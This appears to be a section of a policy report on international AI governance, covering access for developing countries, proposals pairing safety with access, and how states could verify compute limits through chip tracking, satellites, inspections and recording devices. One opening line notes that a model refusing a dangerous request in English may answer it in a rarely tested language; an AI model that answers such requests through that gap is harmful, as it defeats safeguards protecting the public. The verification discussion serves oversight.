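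India made access to AI the main theme of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. One of the declaration's voluntary initiatives, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, promotes affordable access to basic AI resources. Another, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of safety tools, tests and good practices. The declaration did not create a duty to report incidents. AI companies separately promised to improve testing in more languages. This also matters for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer rarely tested.

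**Brazil and the BRICS**, a group of emerging economies that also includes Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the center of global governance, respect for each country's digital sovereignty, more cooperation on open-source AI and help for developing countries to build capacity. They acknowledged AI's risks but did not propose an alert system. The statement's support for both sovereignty and the UN fits Russia's later insistence on national controls as well as Lula's call for regulation, but the group would find it difficult to combine the two in one plan.

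**African states** have put more emphasis on investment. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy covers infrastructure, skills, data and risk reduction. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration proposing a $60 billion AI fund, drawn from public, private and philanthropic money. When the Security Council discussed military AI, Ghana worried that the technology would reinforce existing hierarchies, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute.

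**Small states** have concentrated on sharing what they know. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI Playbook for Small States, which collects practical experience for governments with few specialists. A later edition could include model instructions for an official who receives a warning about an AI agent. The official would then know whom to call and which records to save, even if nobody in the ministry had handled such a case.

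### Watched but unserved

Many developing countries could reasonably object to a monitoring system designed by the states and companies that build frontier models. Its designers would decide which dangers matter and when a model is too dangerous to share. They might track chip shipments and customers in poorer countries closely while keeping their own laboratories private. If a warning then led a developer to suspend a model, a clinic in a country with no say in the decision could lose a tool it depended on, harming patients who had not shared in the profits from the model.

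*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, warns that most nations will reject binding rules if countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". It cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives. All 193 UN members can now take part in the Global Dialogue, and WAICO includes many developing countries, but neither gives them access to what frontier laboratories know.

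Supporters of monitoring can reply that warnings protect weak states most. These states rely on foreign software, are less able to detect attacks and have fewer backup systems. Stauffacher describes how dependence can spread harm. After attacks on data centers in the Gulf during fighting in June 2026, outages disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighboring countries that had no part in the conflict. These were attacks on buildings rather than AI incidents, but a failure in a widely used AI service could spread similarly.

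The reply holds only if the recipient can act on the warning. For an attack that a country could stop if it knew in time, the benefit of a warning depends on two chances:

*benefit = chance of missing the attack without a warning × chance of acting on the warning in time*

Suppose, only as an illustration, that a well-equipped country would miss 20% of such attacks without help and could act on 90% of warnings. A poorly equipped country would miss 80% but could act on only 20% of warnings:

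- well-equipped country: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- poorly equipped country: 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16
- poorly equipped country after training, when it can act on 60% of warnings: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The poorer country needs the warnings far more than the richer one, but it gains slightly less from them without training and almost three times as much with it. The capacity-building that some governments rank first may therefore also make a warning system useful to them, provided that they spend some of the money on incident response.

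Access to AI models can help protect against attacks. Delangue reminded the Council of the less restricted Chinese model that had helped Hugging Face in July, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). He considered the biggest risk an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and everyone else. A government that could use only heavily restricted models might be unable to investigate an attack on its systems. But attackers can use unrestricted models too, so wider access does not always favor the defender.

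### Proposals that join safety to access

Some of the proposals try to provide both:

| Proposal | Safety | Access | How it joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stauffacher's three layers | Binding rules for the most powerful systems | Open models, shared regional computing and development aid | A single negotiated bargain |
| New Delhi declaration | Shared safety tools and tests | A charter on affordable AI resources | Voluntary initiatives in the same declaration |
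| President Macron's UN speech | Independent audits of AI models | Computing power and language models in every region | Each region can examine the systems it uses |
| Delangue's statement | Disclosure of what agents did | More open-source AI tools | Defenders have both the evidence and the tools |

Stauffacher's plan is the most detailed. It is modeled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on special standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left most other regulation to individual states. For AI, binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced systems for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models that showed abilities well beyond earlier ones and were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, ten to a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Countries would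 cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves.

In return, countries with advanced AI would help others adapt open models to their own languages and services, and development banks would fund shared computing centers. Aid programs would also teach officials to evaluate models and respond to incidents. This training connects access to safety most directly, because a computing center could help a country's economy without improving its ability to deal with a warning.

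The model for the bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and Article IV promised cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher notes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered, so he wants access to AI to be "real, funded, and early". Timing would be a problem for AI too, because a ban can take effect with the treaty, while a computing center may take years to build. Negotiators could reduce the risk of another broken promise by making some of the money available before the stricter duties begin.

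Funding is uncertain. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity, but it would rely on voluntary contributions. Countries with frontier developers have selfish reasons to pay. Companies could otherwise move risky work to states outside the agreement, and an attack that first appears in Nairobi may reach New York a few days later.

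Governments could start with a smaller bargain that also has a nuclear precedent. In 1986, states adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents on the same day, one on notifying other countries and one on assistance. Under the second, a country that needs help can ask for experts and equipment, and the states it asks must promptly say whether they can provide them. An AI version could require whoever sends a serious warning to offer technical help with it. A country with few specialists would benefit more from that help than from another email to a public mailbox.

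## Whether states could verify each other's compliance

Several of the proposals depend on verification, but none explains in detail how it would work. The institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call is meant to enable verification, Britain wants outside experts to check how developers manage risks, and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for ways to verify promises. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is true of some promises, since satellite images can show that a country is building a huge data center, but no instrument can show that its army leaves final decisions to people.

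*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers must confirm that a state's declared activities are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones.

### Counting compute

Most methods begin with compute. Software is easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories. The compute that goes into training a model is:

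*training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds*

Chips never work at full capacity for a whole training run, partly because they have to wait for data from each other. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, uses 40% of their capacity and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

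This is about thirty times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The example is realistic, since a data center in Memphis called Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A site of that size would pass the EU threshold in about three days, while a cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than nine months.

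Outsiders can rarely obtain the values needed for the formula themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU relies on figures that developers report, as the United States did under an order it has since revoked. Neither set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to how dangerous a model is. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, developers could match the model in the example with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 40 months, and the EU threshold would no longer cover the new model. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which transfers much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Adapting an existing model usually takes less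 than 1% of the compute of its original training.

A threshold on training computation does not count the computation a model uses after training, and many models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use its abilities without training anything.

A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models every year, because leading developers keep using more compute. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute thresholds are therefore more useful for choosing which developers to examine than for deciding which models are dangerous. Only a few companies and governments can afford the largest training runs, so there would be few developers to examine.

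### Tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, recommends tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding hidden data centers. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could list each chip when it left the factory and record later sales. The registry would miss chips sold before it began and any a country made without declaring them.

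Verifiers can also check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the delay gives an upper limit:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of it, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari thinks a software version needs more engineering but no fundamental research.

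The US Congress may soon require something similar for exported chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would let officials choose between location signals, inspections and statements from companies. An industry association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told one of its sponsors that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

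A chip's location does not show who is using it. In November 2026 the United States restricted chip exports to foreign data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports. A location check would not help enforce that rule, because the chips can stay in an approved country while a customer elsewhere uses them over the internet. Officials would need the data center's customer records.

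Location checks expose few technical secrets, but they show where a country keeps its computing power, possibly including military sites. China has reason to distrust a system that only Americans control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in chips for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking. A mutual system would need servers that both governments trust and would have to cover both American and Chinese chips.

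### Watching data centers from outside

Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centers, has about 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares this with San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. A site this large needs substations and enormous cooling machines, and the latter are hard to hide from satellites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

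A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips needs only about 1.3 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that smaller data centers may show none of the features that usually identify one. Even a very large data center may look like any other industrial building to an analyst who does not already know its location.

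Satellite images work well for checking claims about construction. On 21 April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus 1, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines when the owner had permission for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

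Images reveal much less about computing. Estimates of Colossus 1's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure was 300. Even an exact figure would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy by analyzing a data center's own records of power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

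Any government can buy satellite images without asking permission, and the IAEA has a team that analyzes them for nuclear inspections. The largest AI data centers are also becoming easier to spot, because the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But satellites will show less of a country's computing if the country spreads it over many smaller sites.

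### Declarations and inspections

Outsiders need the operator's help to find out what happens inside a data center. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records this would require. For each job, a company would log the chip-hours, the type of work and other details, such as the user and the model.

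Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had a strong incentive to mislead the auditors. For a company with a million chips like those in the earlier example, 6% would be 60,000 chips. In 90 days, those could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost nineteen times the EU threshold. The audits could therefore confirm that a company had moved most of its compute from research to customers, but could not rule out that it had secretly trained a large model.

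Detailed logs would also help a competitor guess what a company was building and when it might be ready. Companies could publish only the totals and show the full logs to auditors under strict confidentiality.

Inspectors can visit a data center, count its chips and compare the count with the declaration. Ansari rates this method as ready now, since it needs no new technology. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at servers what ran on them the day before, and occasional visits are too infrequent for a site that can pass a threshold in three days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft of a treaty that would ban large-scale training, cites the IAEA's increasing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent.

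Surprise also matters, because an operator who knows the date of an audit has time to prepare for it. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill refers only to "periodic" audits.

### What arms inspectors achieved, and at what cost

Rival powers have accepted very intrusive inspections before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers concealed their design. AI verification would need a similar way to check compliance without revealing model weights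 and code.

Inspectors have been much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a large weapons program. In 1997 the agency's members approved a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

States can also use inspectors' access to spy. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found and destroyed many of Iraq's remaining banned weapons. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and had stopped cooperating with them in 1998.

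Deciding how much inspection is enough is partly a political judgment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

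Daley expects compliance to be harder to verify for AI, because the evidence that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect violations, but also deduce things the host never agreed to reveal. Protecting secrets more closely would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of an agreement could use to demand more access.

AI models, unlike nuclear material, can be copied, which also weakens the comparison with the IAEA. Inspectors who have accounted for every chip in a data center still do not know how many copies of a model exist elsewhere. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one.

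### Devices that record what chips compute

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to look inside a data center without handing its secrets to a rival. Verifiers could use security features built into the chips, attach devices to the cables between chips, or install sensors that measure things like power use. One version, which combines a recording device with repeated calculations, would work as follows:

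1. The operator declares which code, data and model a job uses.
2. A device on the network records cryptographic hashes of the data that pass between the chips.
3. Verifiers choose short parts of the job at random and run them again on a small computing cluster that both sides trust.
4. They check whether the results match the recorded hashes.

The verifiers would need to repeat only a small part of the work. Suppose 1% of a job's segments differ from the declaration. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one of them is:

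*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

This covers only the computers that have the devices. Sensors could show whether a data center uses more power than its declared jobs need, but undeclared sites would remain undetected. The trusted cluster would also have to handle parts of a company's model and data, so both governments would need to guard it and ensure that only the result of each check left the building.

Engineers are still working on verification at a very small scale. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. These are sensible first steps, but a frontier training run can use 100,000 chips or more.

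Estimates of when the technology will be ready depend on the design. Researchers cited by Ansari think chips with built-in compute meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If companies started now, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that countries could verify rules for data centers sooner, within a few years, if they made a serious effort. It considers adding simple devices to data centers and building a data center that both sides have verified, which would avoid the wait for new chips to replace old ones.

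Early versions of hardware-based verification should probably check something simple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests starting with the number of FLOP used in a training run. Governments could use that number to check whether a developer had respected a compute threshold, but not whether the model was safe.

Any device can be tampered with, especially one kept in a building that the inspected state controls. Ansari argues that verifiers should aim to detect tampering, as the IAEA does, rather than to prevent it completely. Each side would also worry about hidden functions in equipment made by the other, so both would need to examine the design and random samples of the finished devices. Some proposals would let the same hardware slow or disable chips remotely. Many governments would refuse that, so they are more likely to accept a verification system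 whose devices can only measure.

### Testing the model itself

Outside evaluators have to test a model to find out what it can do, since even a perfect record of compute would not show that. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because any government can download and test them without permission.

Testing a model whose weights are private requires the developer's cooperation. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already receive some access, but rival governments have no comparable arrangement for unreleased models. Evaluators also need to know that the company is using the same model they tested. A hash of the weights could confirm this at a given moment, but any further training would change the hash and might change the model's abilities, so someone would have to decide when to repeat the tests.

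The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of current testing methods. Testing also puts both sides' secrets at risk, since evaluators may learn how a model works and the developer may learn which tests its next model must pass.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Laboratory staff may know about a secret project or a misleading declaration long before outsiders can detect it. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, confidential interviews with staff and the use of national intelligence. Governments could start all three without new technology. The whistleblower channels promised in the Paris Call are a beginning, but an international system would also have to protect people whose own government wanted to silence them.

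The Soviet biological weapons program shows how valuable such people can be and how long a state can keep a secret without them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while secretly expanding its program. Western governments learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989. A warning about AI that was delayed this long would be useless.

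A whistleblower may be wrong, or may reveal trade secrets that have nothing to do with a violation. Intelligence agencies often cannot show their evidence to other countries without exposing how they got it. Reports from either source are therefore better used as a reason to request an inspection than as proof of a violation.

### Which promises could be checked

| Promise | Can others check it? | Means or obstacle |
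|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a safety framework by a certain date | Now | The published document |
| A country does not expand a known giant data center | Now | Satellite images and permits |
| An open-weight model passed certain tests | Now | Anyone with enough computers can repeat them |
| Declared data centers stay switched off | Now, if inspectors have access | Power readings and people on site |
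| Exported chips stay in an approved country | Probably soon | Replies to trusted servers |
| A developer declares every training run above a threshold | Perhaps within several years | Recording devices, though secret sites could remain |
| A company uses only the model that evaluators tested | Perhaps within several years | Hashes and repeated calculations |
| A government reports every serious AI incident | No | Silence may mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it |
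| People make the final decision in major military operations | No | Secret systems and software that operators can change quickly |
| Nobody uses AI to develop biological weapons | No | The work may need little compute and ordinary laboratory equipment |

A complete halt would be easier to verify than a moderate limit. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification devices would let the data centers run again for permitted uses, so governments that dislike drastic restrictions have a reason to fund verification research.

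Better technology would help less with the last three promises in the table. The AI system that Trump offered for the Biological Weapons Convention could not prove that no one was breaking the rules. Trump and Xi's reported understanding on military AI would depend mainly on trust and each country's own intelligence gathering.

Governments can exchange incident warnings without full verification, but they are unlikely to accept a limit on training without it. Daley adds that a country which expects even a small lead to become permanent has little reason to accept any monitoring. American officials who believe whoever wins the AI race wins everything may take that view.

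Researchers can develop verification tools before their governments agree on a limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese, American and European researchers, calls for more research and testing of methods that both countries can trust. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two treaties limiting the size of such explosions, signed in the 1970s, entered into force in 1990. The United States and China could start smaller, with a team from each country trying to confirm what one rack of chips in the other country had computed.
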